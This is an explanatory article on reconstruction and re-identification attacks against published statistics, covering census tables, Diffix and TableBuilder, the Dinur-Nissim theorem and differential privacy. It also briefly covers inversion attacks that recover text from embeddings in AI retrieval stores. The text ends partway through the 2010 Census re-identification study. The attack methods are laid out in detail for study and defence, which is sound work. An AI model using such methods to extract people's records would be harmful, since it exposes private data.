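# Reconstruction attacks on official statistics and on AI retrieval stores

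## Published tables, stored embeddings and the attacks on them

A reconstruction attack rebuilds individual records from statistics or answers computed from them. National statistical agencies met the problem first. They collect information from people and businesses under a promise of confidentiality, then publish many totals about the same people. An outsider can often reconstruct individual records by searching for those that fit all the totals at once, although agencies long assumed that a total over enough people concealed each of them. Operators of AI systems now face a related problem. Many of these systems search a database of texts before answering a question, and the database holds numerical codes from which researchers have recovered much of the original wording. In both cases, it matters how much an outsider can recover and how much of that they could have guessed anyway.

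### From records to tables

An agency starts from microdata, a file with one record for each person, household or business. *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna and Haubach, 2019) gives age, race, sex and income as typical entries in a person's record. Software counts the records that share a combination of characteristics, such as married people in their twenties, and each count fills one cell of a table. Business tables more often add up a quantity such as revenue. These and other totals computed from microdata are called tabulations.

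The US Census Bureau publishes some figures for areas as small as a census block, which sometimes has only one resident. The 2010 Census produced more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, according to the bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021). Leaving out names does not make that much detail safe. About 57 percent of the people counted in 2010 were the only ones in their block with their particular sex, age, race and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, according to the bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021).

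Disclosure avoidance is the agencies' name for the methods that keep published statistics from revealing individual responses. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a 2005 primer by US federal statisticians, works through several of them on an invented table of delinquent children, by county and by the education of the head of their household:

| County | Total | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
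|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 20 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Beta | 55 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Gamma | 25 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Delta | 35 | 12 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 135 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 20 |

The primer treats any count below five as sensitive, so six cells here are sensitive. McKenna and Haubach explain that when a count is two, one of the two people can find herself in the table, subtract herself from the count and perhaps work out who the other is.

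Suppression withholds such cells. Withholding only one cell in a row achieves nothing, since anyone can subtract the rest from the row total, so the agency must also withhold some non-sensitive cells, known as complementary suppressions. Even then, a reader may be able to work out a withheld count. Suppose the agency withholds the six sensitive cells plus Beta's medium and high counts and Delta's low count, so that every row and column has at least two gaps. A reader can add up the Alpha and Beta rows and subtract the medium and high columns, which cancels the unknown counts that these rows and columns share. The totals give 20 + 55 − 35 − 30 = 10, and the visible cells account for 9 of that, so Alpha's very-high count must be 1. The primer gives another pattern that does protect the table, but it withholds nine of the sixteen inner cells. For real tables, agencies use optimisation software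 to choose the cells.

Coarsening means publishing less detail. In *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?*, a post for the demographic research organisation Population Reference Bureau (PRB), Mather (2026) lists rounding, merging small areas and giving ranges in place of exact counts. One rounding rule that the Census Bureau applied to custom tables from the 2000 and 2010 censuses keeps zero as zero, turns 1 to 7 into 4, and rounds anything larger to the nearest multiple of 5. If the agency instead merges Alpha with Gamma, and the high column with the very-high column, the smallest count in the table rises to 9, but the table no longer shows anything about Alpha alone. A merger that protects one table may also fail when a second table groups the same people differently.

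In swapping, the agency changes the microdata before computing any tables. It picks some records, finds a similar record elsewhere for each, and exchanges their locations. In the primer's example, the agency swaps a boy in Alpha with a boy in Beta who has the same race and household income but whose head of household has more education. It swaps four of Alpha's twenty records this way, which changes Alpha's row but leaves its total correct.

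| Alpha's row | Total | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 20 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After suppression | 20 | 15 | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| After rounding | 20 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After swapping | 20 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the actual census, the Bureau aimed its swaps at households that were unique in their block, and matched each with a household of the same size and the same number of adults. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* describes how, in 2010, the Bureau swapped the data of a white couple on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household. The Bureau kept its swapping rate secret, so users of the tables could not tell how far to trust a small count.

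The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) divides all these methods into those that deliberately introduce error, such as swapping, and those that only reduce the information released, such as suppression and merging. This distinction now matters legally in the United States. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), a June 2026 order bars the Bureau from using noise infusion, which means random changes to the data, including swapping and synthetic records. The Bureau may still coarsen data and, as a last resort, suppress it.

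### How a retrieval store works

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which doesn't include a hospital's letters or a company's contracts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the missing text when someone asks a question. The operator splits the documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model, usually a neural network, converts each passage into a list of numbers called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. The passages and their embeddings make up the retrieval store. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that operators commonly keep the embeddings with a cloud service such as Pinecone or Milvus.

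The same model embeds each question, and the database looks for the stored embeddings nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The software adds the passages behind the few best matches to the question and sends both to the language model, which writes the answer. A search for how long a new father may stay at home can therefore find a passage on parental leave that shares almost no words with the question, and that a keyword search might miss.

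Each cell in a table combines data from many people, and agencies have always relied partly on this aggregation to protect privacy. An embedding lacks that protection because it encodes a single passage, and its usefulness for search depends on how faithfully it captures the passage's meaning. Feng and colleagues trace inversion attacks, which recover a text from its embedding, to this tie between the numbers and the text.

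### What attackers see and what they want

Anyone can download published tables, and an agency cannot take them back. Stored embeddings are normally protected by access controls, so the attacker might be a dishonest employee of the hosting company or a thief after a breach. Feng and colleagues also assume that this attacker can run the embedding model on any text, which is realistic when the model is sold publicly. An attacker who sees only a system's answers has less information, but needs only an ordinary account and can choose the questions. Statisticians know a similar attacker from online services that build tables on request. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* already contained a warning that a sequence of requests might expose confidential data even if the agency had protected each reply separately.

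Attackers also differ in their aims. Reconstruction recovers the records or the text. The U.S. Census Bureau compares reconstruction to a giant Sudoku, in which every published number narrows down the missing ones. Re-identification attaches a name to an unnamed record and does not require reconstruction. After Netflix released film ratings from nearly 500,000 customers without their names, researchers described how to pick out a customer 96 percent of the time from eight ratings and their approximate dates.

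An attacker may instead want one attribute of a known person. Another of the primer's invented tables shows a county with two recipients of a benefit, both in the $40 to $59 band, so anybody who knows that a neighbour there receives the benefit also knows roughly how much. Finally, the attacker may only want to learn whether a person's record is present. Although this reveals almost nothing in a census of everybody, presence in a file of delinquent children reveals the sensitive fact itself, and the same may be true of a store of a clinic's letters.

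An attacker can combine these aims. In an example from the Bureau's handbook, Alice knows that Bob is an adult and that two people live on his block. The tables show that one is "White Alone" and the other is "Some Other Race Alone", but Alice can't tell which is Bob. If she reconstructs the full records and finds that the white resident is a child, she learns that Bob is listed as "Some Other Race Alone".

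### Measuring harm against a baseline

If Alice knows only that Bob lived in Montana in 2010, she can guess that he reported "White Alone", because 89.4 percent of the state's respondents did. Her guess would be just as good if Bob had never filled in the form. But if Bob is the only resident of his block and the block's table shows one person of some other race, what Alice learns comes from his own data, because the table would be empty without his response.

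The baseline for judging an attack is how often an attacker would guess right if the target's own data were not in the release. Getting the race of 90 percent of Montanans right shows little, because guessing the majority race for everyone would do about as well. An attack that is right about far fewer people could be serious if those people are not in the majority.

The standard illustration is a study of smoking. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, use the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who now sees a young chain smoker can infer a raised risk of lung cancer, and an insurer may charge the smoker more for it. A smoker born after 1972 cannot have been in the data, and taking part would have changed the inference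 little. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes a hypothetical participant, Rick, whose insurer raises his premium after such a study. The study would have reached the same conclusion without Rick, and the insurer would still have raised his premium.

*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) objects that a model learned from a whole population can predict private facts about individuals quite accurately, including facts they never disclosed to anyone. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had acknowledged this in 2006 with an example: if you know that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, a survey of Lithuanians reveals her height. Dwork's reply, which *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes, was that a bad disclosure may still happen, but "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".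 Dwork also proved with Moni Naor that no useful release can rule out every disclosure of this kind.

The objectors are right that the harm is real, and a person who suffers it will not care which kind it was. But the only sure remedy would be to suppress the finding, which would leave little point in collecting the data. The baseline separates out the harm that an agency can prevent while still publishing something.

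### Differential privacy and a single protected count

Differential privacy turns this comparison into a mathematical condition. Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith presented it in 2006. Take two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's record. They are neighbouring databases. Some authors form the second by deleting the record, others by replacing it; Kifer and colleagues use replacement for the 2020 Census, because the Bureau had already published the exact national total. Let M be the program that produces the publication, random steps included. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

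Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

The inequality also holds with the two databases swapped, so it limits both increases and decreases in an output's probability. At ε = 0, the output contains no information about anyone's record and no useful information about the population. At ε = 1, one person's record can raise or lower the probability of an output by a factor of at most 2.72.

The condition holds whatever else the attacker knows. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, consider an attacker who has everybody's record except the target's. If this attacker initially puts the probability of a fact about the target at 50 percent, a release with ε = 0.1 can move that probability only to between 48 and 52 percent. By the same formula, a release with ε = 1 can move it to between 27 and 73 percent.

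A single count shows how an agency meets the condition. Kifer and colleagues imagine data with 523 women aged 52, one of them called Jessie. If someone replaced her record with that of a 60-year-old man, the count would be 522. Should the agency publish 523 exactly, an attacker who knows all the other records can subtract and learn that Jessie is a woman of 52. So the agency adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). It has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. (This form suits a figure that one person can change by at most 1; a figure that one person can change more needs proportionally wider noise.)

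If ε = 0.5 and the published figure is 525, its density is 0.092 if the true count is 523 and 0.056 if it is 522. The ratio is 1.65, or e^0.5, which is the permitted limit. No output can exceed this limit, because its distances to 523 and 522 never differ by more than 1. An attacker who starts with even odds about Jessie's record therefore ends at 62 percent at most. The noise stays within 6 of zero about 95 percent of the time, which hardly affects a count of 523 but would obscure the count of one child in Alpha's medium column.

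Privacy losses add up across releases. If the agency publishes the same count twice, with fresh noise and ε = 0.5 each time, the total is ε = 1. Repeated releases are dangerous because an attacker can average away the noise. After a hundred such releases, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.28 and the total ε is 50, which makes the guarantee worthless. An agency therefore sets a privacy budget, the total loss it will allow across everything it publishes. The 2020 Census stated its budget in a related unit, ρ. Further calculation on the published figures, such as rounding 525.3 to 525, adds no privacy loss.

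The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. A census can put everything about a person into a single record. In a retrieval store the natural record is a passage, so the guarantee for a patient who appears in forty letters can be up to forty times weaker than the ε for one passage indicates. An agency needs a privacy budget whatever method it uses, because sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions reveal the records behind them.

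## The reconstruction theorem and its first tests on real systems

Anyone with a pencil can undo exact tables about a handful of people. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, invent a block with seven residents. A fictional agency records each resident's age, sex, race (only Black or white, for simplicity) and marital status, and withholds any figure based on fewer than three people. It publishes these:

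| Group | Count | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

Multiplying a group's count by its mean age gives the sum of its members' ages. The four Black residents' ages add up to 194 and the three Black females' ages to 110, so the one Black male, whose row the agency withheld, is 84. The middle Black female is 36, so the ages of the youngest and oldest females add up to 74. The median age of all four Black residents, 51, is halfway between the ages of the second- and third-youngest. The second-youngest is 36, so the third-youngest is 66 and the youngest is 8.

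The males' ages add up to 132. Subtracting the 84-year-old man's age leaves 48 for the two white males, and since the median male age is 30, they are 30 and 18. The white woman is 134 − 110 = 24. Only marital status is still unknown. The six adults' ages add up to 258 and those of the four married adults to 216, so the two single adults' ages add up to 42, and only the residents aged 18 and 24 fit. The attacker now has all seven records, complete except for names.

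Software can do the search for larger problems. Garfinkel and colleagues translated the same table into a logical formula with 6,755 true-or-false variables. A free solver found the answer in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop and confirmed that it was the only one. Withholding more rows can still leave some residents exposed. Without the female and male rows, eight sets of residents fit the table, but all eight include the man of 84 and the three Black females. If the agency instead withholds the row for Black females, two sets fit, and both include a white woman of 24 and a married man of 30.

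Anything true of every dataset that fits the published figures must be true of the real data, even when the figures aren't enough to reconstruct all of it with certainty. In *Research highlights*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines describes a later attack by Liu, Xiao and colleagues that relies on this. Their software lists claims such as "exactly one person in this block is 70" and proves which of them hold in every dataset that fits. This lets it pick out individuals from far fewer statistics than a full reconstruction needs.

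### Dinur and Nissim's theorem

This arithmetic relies on exact figures, so a small random error in each would spoil it. Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how large the errors must be to stop an attacker who makes many more queries, in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*.

Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people, say 1 for those with a certain disease and 0 for the rest. The attacker knows who is in the database and may name any subset of them and ask how many have the disease. The system may distort each answer by any amount up to E in either direction.

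Suppose first that the attacker has unlimited time and asks about all 2^n subsets. The attacker then picks any list of n bits whose total for each subset is within E of the answer. The true list qualifies, so at least one exists. Dinur and Nissim proved that every such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

To prove this, suppose a qualifying list is wrong about more than 4E people. Some of them are sick people listed as healthy, and the others are healthy people listed as sick. One of these two groups must have more than 2E members; call it S. Every mistake within S goes the same way, so the true total for S and the list's total differ by the full size of S, which is more than 2E. The attacker asked about every subset, and so asked about S without needing to know which subset it was. The system's answer was within E of the true total, and it was also within E of the list's total, because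 the list qualified. The two totals therefore differ by at most 2E, which is a contradiction.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 bits right. That is better than guessing, which would get about 500 right if half the people have the disease. But if only 100 have it, an attacker could call everyone healthy and get 900 right without making any queries. For a rare condition, the theorem guarantees an improvement over this baseline only when E is smaller.

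Nobody can ask 2^1,000 questions, and with errors this large no attack can succeed with far fewer. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues explain why in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020). A system could secretly discard a random half of the records and answer from the rest, doubling each count. Nobody could recover the discarded bits, yet the error in every answer would stay within 5 percent of n until the number of questions grew exponentially with n.

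Dinur and Nissim's second result covers an attacker with an ordinary computer, who needs to ask about only a fixed multiple of n randomly chosen subsets. The attacker treats each secret bit as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Each answer adds the constraint that the unknowns in that subset must add up to within E of it. Standard linear programming software can quickly find numbers that meet these constraints, and the attacker rounds each to 0 or 1. With high probability, the number of wrong bits is at most a constant times E², so the attacker recovers nearly everything if E is well below √n.

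The square comes from the way mistakes cancel. Take a list of bits that is wrong about d people. About half of them fall into any random subset, where some push the total up and others push it down. Even when the two kinds balance overall, the random choice leaves a typical discrepancy of √d/2, much as 100 coin tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. Once d is a large enough multiple of E², this discrepancy usually exceeds 2E, and fewer than one random question in four lets the bad list pass. The chance that it passes n questions is then below 1 in 4^n. There are only 2^n possible lists, so the chance that any bad one survives is below 1 in 2^n. (This argument covers lists of whole bits. Allowing fractions makes the search fast but the proof harder.)

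An error of √n is 10 people in a group of 100, or 10%, but 1,000 people in a population of a million, or 0.1%. Noise large enough to stop this attack would therefore hardly affect a count for a big city, but it could make a count for a single block useless. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that many statistical agencies add less noise than this.

Later researchers relaxed the assumptions. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, found that an efficient attack on randomly weighted sums still succeeds when less than about 23.9 percent of the answers are wildly wrong, as long as the others are accurate enough. Their linear program looks for the numbers that minimize the sum of all the discrepancies, rather than requiring every answer to be within E, so a few bad answers have little effect. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues add that an attacker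 with unlimited time needs only 51 percent of the answers to be accurate, and that the secrets may be whole numbers, such as ages, as well as bits.

### What the theorem leaves open

The efficient result is asymptotic. It describes how the number of mistakes grows with n and E, and its constants could in principle be too large for the result to matter for a real database. It also needs many questions of a suitable kind, such as counts over random subsets or counts of people who share several traits, like blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Histograms, which put each person in exactly one bar, are not suitable, and neither are counts of everyone below each of a series of ages. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues note that a system can answer both with differential privacy and errors far smaller than √n.

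Errors above √n don't guarantee privacy either. A system that discards half its records defeats the efficient attack but may still reveal everything about the half it keeps.

Desfontaines recalls that people outside universities largely ignored the theorem because it was unclear whether it applied to real releases. The law also gave them little reason to take it seriously. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, cite guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that tests anonymisation against a "motivated intruder" with no specialist expertise. A company could argue that purely theoretical attacks fell outside such a standard. Cohen and Nissim attacked a commercial product to counter that argument.

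### The attack on Diffix

Diffix, from the German company Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a database and answers unlimited counting queries with a little noise added. According to Aircloak, the French data protection authority had evaluated Diffix and found that it met European law's standard for anonymity. From December 2017 to May 2018, the company paid bounties of up to $5,000 for successful attacks, under the rules in *Procedures and Rules for Phase 1 of the Diffix Bounty Program* (Francis, 2018).

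Diffix adds a layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each condition in a query. This blocks the obvious version of the attack, in which an analyst specifies a random subset by listing its members. Each member listed requires its own condition, so the layers add up to noise of order √n, as much as the theorem requires. Diffix also hides small counts and rejects many kinds of query.

Cohen and Nissim therefore needed to describe a random-looking subset in very few words, and they did it with arithmetic on the client numbers. One query doubled each client's number, raised the result to the power 0.7, and counted only the clients for whom the third decimal digit was below 5. Whether a client passes this test is close to random, but Diffix treated the whole formula as a single condition. By changing the multiplier, the power, the digit and the test, they produced 3,500 different queries.

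Cohen and Nissim attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to learn which loans had status C. They began with the 73 clients numbered between 2000 and 3000. The noise in each answer had a standard deviation of 4, about half of √73. Some of the 3,500 answers would by chance have been off by 12 or more, so they used the program of Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, which tolerates such errors. It classified all 73 loans correctly. They repeated the attack on three more ranges, targeting a different loan status in one of them, and got all 455 records right. Guessing the more common answer for every loan would have done as well only if, within each range, either all the loans had the target status or none did.

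Their simulations show how noise and fewer queries reduce the attack's accuracy. For 100 people and 2,550 queries, average accuracy fell below 99 percent when the noise had a standard deviation of 5, and below 95 percent at 7. With a standard deviation of 4, the attack needed 1,150 queries to pass 95 percent. Every linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop. In another simulation, the attacker didn't know the client numbers and tried to identify which of 100 possible numbers were in use. The attack found 11 of the 12 real ones, with no false positives.

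Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible score, and it banned mathematical functions on columns in which most values each belong to only one person, such as client numbers. The ban held until the second bounty programme in 2020. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues' *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020) describes how Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got round it by doing arithmetic on the pick-up latitudes in a table of taxi rides. So many rides had a latitude of zero that Diffix didn't classify the column as identifying, but among about 450 rides of three particular lengths, every latitude was different. The team worked out, with more than 95 percent accuracy, who had paid in cash. By attacking one digit at a time, they also recovered about 90 percent of the values in a column of social security numbers. Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic inside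 rounding functions, which blocks this method but not other ways of choosing a random-looking subset.

### The attack on TableBuilder

In August 2009, the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) released TableBuilder, an online tool that lets users design their own census tables. Its designers foresaw that a user might request the same table repeatedly and average away the noise that the tool adds to counts. *A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables* (Marley and Leaver, 2011) describes their solution, a fixed look-up table of noise values. If two cells count exactly the same people, the software gives them the same noise, however the user phrased the requests. It also keeps the noise within fixed limits and hides small counts.

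Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, defeated this rule with requests that count different people but lead to the same total. Asghar's blog post *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* illustrates the method with invented counts for the Sydney suburb of Redfern, in which 301 men fall into seven age bands. The oldest band, 70 to 79, has only three men, which TableBuilder would show as zero.

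The attacker asks for the number of men aged 10 to 59 and the number aged 60 to 79, and adds the two noisy answers. The attacker then does the same for men aged 10 to 49 and 50 to 79. The true sum is 301 each time, but the groups have different members, so each answer carries new noise. The seven age bands can be split into two groups in 63 ways. If the noise is at most 2 in either direction and all values are equally likely, the average of the 63 sums has a standard deviation of only 0.25, and rounding it will usually give exactly 301. The attacker repeats the procedure without the oldest band, gets 298, and subtracts to find the hidden count of three men in that band. Each additional band roughly doubles the number of splits, and twelve bands allow 2,047.

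For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on the ABS algorithm with invented data instead of the census. They targeted a column with 107 possible values, with noise of up to 2 added to each count. Using 200 splits per value, they recovered all 107 counts, including six that the software had hidden. Guessing zero every time would have got 56 right. They also recovered 93 percent of the counts for real ages from a 1994 US census extract, using 250 splits each against noise of up to 5. Keeping the noise limit secret did not help much, because a second attack could work it out. Adding the noisy counts of men and women and subtracting the noisy count of everyone leaves only noise, and its extremes over many groups reveal the limit.

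The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) disputed what this meant for the census, calling the academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist" in its *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019). It argued that nobody could reconstruct the entire census through TableBuilder because the tool did not contain the entire census, and that the academics had overlooked its registration process and its monitoring of users. A spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified* said the ABS had worked with the researchers since early 2017, had already reduced the detail available in some versions, and had no evidence that anyone's privacy had suffered.

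The ABS was right about the scale of the attack. Asghar and Kaafar also wrote that they saw no clear way to run a Dinur-Nissim attack through the interface, because users can't select arbitrary subsets of people. But the ABS did not dispute the arithmetic in its reply, and an attacker who uncovers a hidden count of one learns that only one person in the data has those traits. The ABS also told the researchers that it would limit the number of queries per user. A limit addresses the cause, but it would have to be low, because about 100 queries per count were enough to recover most of the counts in the test with noise of up to 2, and several users could pool their answers.

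ABS methodologists took a more favourable view of the method. Bailie and Chien (2019), in *ABS perturbation methodology through the lens of differential privacy*, concluded that the noise protects against disclosure in aggregate census tables. *On the Connection Between the ABS Perturbation Methodology and Differential Privacy* calculates ε for the method, and also δ, a small allowance for cases in which the ε limit fails. However, the calculation covers a single fixed count, and the averaging attack uses hundreds of counts.

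### Why repeating the noise fails

Adding the same noise each time a question is repeated stops an attacker from averaging the noise away, but neither attack needed to repeat questions. Cohen and Nissim's 3,500 queries were all different, and each added new information about the same 73 people. A rule that recognises repeated questions has no effect on different questions with related answers, and detecting every such relation is computationally infeasible in general.

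The rule can itself leak information. Suppose an attacker knows that nine of the ten people in a group are married and wants to know whether the tenth is too. The attacker asks for the group's size and then for the number of married people in it. If the tenth person is married, both questions cover the same ten people, so the noise is the same and the answers must match. Different answers therefore prove that the tenth person is unmarried. Asghar and Kaafar report that others had already documented this attack on the TableBuilder algorithm.

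*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) exploited a similar weakness in Diffix. Part of Diffix's noise depends on which records a query covers, so the pattern of noise across many queries reveals whether a target's record is among those covered. Aircloak planned to drop any query condition that affected very few people. In their conference slides, Gadotti and Rocher objected that this did not address the core vulnerability and might introduce a new one.

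Asghar and Kaafar conclude that noise must grow with the number of different questions. To withstand t queries of the kind they used, the noise must be of order √t, which matches Dinur and Nissim's limit when t is about n. Repeating the noise for identical requests is still worthwhile because it avoids using privacy budget on them, but any system that keeps its noise within fixed limits will eventually fail if it answers enough different questions. An agency that publishes a fixed set of tables can at least count its answers in advance. The 2010 US Census released about 7.7 billion statistics that could not be derived from one another, or 25 per resident. Garfinkel and colleagues concluded from that number that reconstructing the whole national file was theoretically possible.

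## The attack on the 2010 US Census and the dispute over what it proved

The Census Bureau tested that possibility on its own tables. Its scientists reconstructed records from the 2010 publications, attached names to them, and compared the results with the confidential responses, a check that an outsider could not have made. They reported the first results in 2019 and released details in 2021, during a lawsuit in which Alabama tried unsuccessfully to make the Bureau return to its older methods. Critics found serious faults in those early figures. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) gives a full account and answers some but not all of the objections.

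The attack mattered because the Bureau had far looser rules for tables than for microdata, which made sense only if nobody could turn the tables into microdata. Its 2010 public microdata sample contained a tenth of the records, identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, and showed no category with fewer than 10,000 people nationwide. The main tables had no minimums.

### From tables to records

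Anyone can reconstruct the records for some blocks without software. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident in 2010. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was male and aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. No single table contains all of these facts, but a reader can combine them into one record.

Reconstructing larger blocks takes some arithmetic. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, derive a complete list of records for the 50 women aged 22 to 24 in a Manhattan block. The tables show 44 of them as white and 43 as white and not Hispanic, so one white woman is Hispanic. Five are Asian, and none of these is Hispanic because the block has no Hispanic Asian residents. The tables also show two Hispanic women in this age group, so the second must be the one remaining woman, who reported some other race.

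Abowd and colleagues automated the search for the whole country. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, or about 5 billion of the more than 150 billion published statistics, and tried to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The census has 63 race categories, including combinations, and two ethnicity categories, Hispanic and non-Hispanic. Every published count is a sum over individual records, so it gives a linear equation. The unknowns must be whole numbers because they count people, which makes the problem an integer program. For each area, the commercial solver Gurobi searched for a set of records that satisfied all the equations and stopped at the first one it found.

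The age tables narrow the search considerably. Two of them give the exact number of males and females in each block in 38 age bands: single years up to 21, then bands of two to five years, and a last band for everyone 85 and over. Any solution therefore has the right number of people of each sex in each band, and can be wrong only about race, ethnicity, and the exact age of people over 21. Tables for census tracts, which typically contain 1,200 to 8,000 people, add single years of age but don't show which block each person lives in.

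The full solution for one 16-person block in Jefferson County, Alabama, where nobody is Hispanic, looks like this:

| | Ages of Black residents | Ages of white residents |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 1, 17, 30–34, 45–49, 55–59 | 67–69 |
| Female | 18, 30–34, 35–39, 45–49, 55–59, 55–59, 75–79 | 55–59, 70–74, 70–74 |

The age tables give the residents' sexes and age bands, and a race table shows that twelve are Black and four are white. Another table, limited to non-Hispanic white residents, gives the sex and age band of those four: a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59, and two women aged 70 to 74. Everyone else is Black, including the other two women aged 55 to 59. No other set of 16 records fits the tables, so someone who knows that a man of 68 lives in this block can look up his race.

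### How much two solutions can differ

A solver that stops at the first solution may miss others that fit the tables equally well. Abowd and colleagues therefore ran another integer program to find each block's solution variability, the largest share of its records that can differ between two solutions. If this share is zero, only one set of records can have produced the tables. The calculation uses only published numbers, so an attacker can do it too.

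Solution variability is zero in 70 percent of populated blocks, so the tables determine every record there exactly, with age in 38 bands. Those blocks are home to 97 million people, a little under a third of the population. In the next 5 percent of blocks, home to another 34 million people, at most 3.4 percent of the records can differ between solutions. For the country as a whole, the limit is 20.1 percent. An earlier run without two of the race tables determined the records of only 83 million people exactly. Adding tables lowers the variability, so an attacker who used more than 34 sets could probably determine more records.

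These results bear on critics' objection to the early figures. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would assign people different identities. He concluded that the Bureau's matches proved little because it had picked only one of these reconstructions. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) made a similar case in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*.

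But a huge number of solutions may differ very little. In a block of 20 adults, each with a different combination of sex and five-year age band, about 95 trillion sets of exact ages fit the bands, even if the tables determine everything else about these people. Each person's race is the same in all of these solutions, so an attacker who wants to know someone's race doesn't need to know which set of ages is correct.

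The objection does hold for exact age. Only 46.6 percent of the reconstructed records match an original response from the same block when ages must be exact, compared with 91.9 percent when ages are in bands. The lower figure is close to the one the Bureau first announced, and it means the attack is a poor way to learn an adult's exact age. Muralidhar and Ruggles observe that the Bureau has since shifted its focus to age groups. That change is reasonable, since an attacker who already knows a target's age needs only the right band to find the record.

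Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) replied to Muralidhar in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, writing that he had used an incorrect version of the 2010 data schema and studied an unrepresentative block. They also pointed out that an attacker works without the confidential data, so if differences between solutions hindered the attack, they would already have lowered the success rates the Bureau measured.

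Two critics, Muralidhar and Ruggles, go further than the Bureau on one point. They calculate that simple look-ups recover everyone's records in 88 percent of occupied blocks, although they use seven race categories instead of 63. They say this refutes the Bureau's claim that advances in computing had created the risk, and they doubt that the Bureau could have overlooked such a simple method in 2010. They are right that most of the reconstruction needs no new technology. But in arguing this they concede that outsiders can reconstruct the records, so the only remaining question is whether that harms anyone.

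### Attaching names to swapped records

The Bureau had swapped households before it computed any 2010 table, so even a perfect reconstruction yields the swapped file and not the original responses. Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the people most at risk stayed protected. Abowd and colleagues had both files and could compare them. Nationally, 96.4 percent of the records in the swapped file match an original record from the same block when ages are grouped into bands. In blocks of fewer than ten people, 74 percent do. The 68-year-old white man in Jefferson County is certainly in the swapped file, but the Bureau may have moved his household's record there from another block.

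To attach names, the team used two files. One combined commercial records that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. Its quality was poor, with only 37 percent of its usable entries matching the census on a person's block, sex and age band. The other file held the block, sex and age of 276 million people exactly as recorded in the census, without race or ethnicity. It represents an attacker with excellent information, such as a business or government body that keeps good records on its targets.

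For each reconstructed record, the software searched the name file for the first unused person with the same block, sex and exact age. It then retried the unmatched records using age bands instead of exact age. The team assigned each linked person the race and ethnicity from the reconstructed record and compared these with the person's original, unswapped response.

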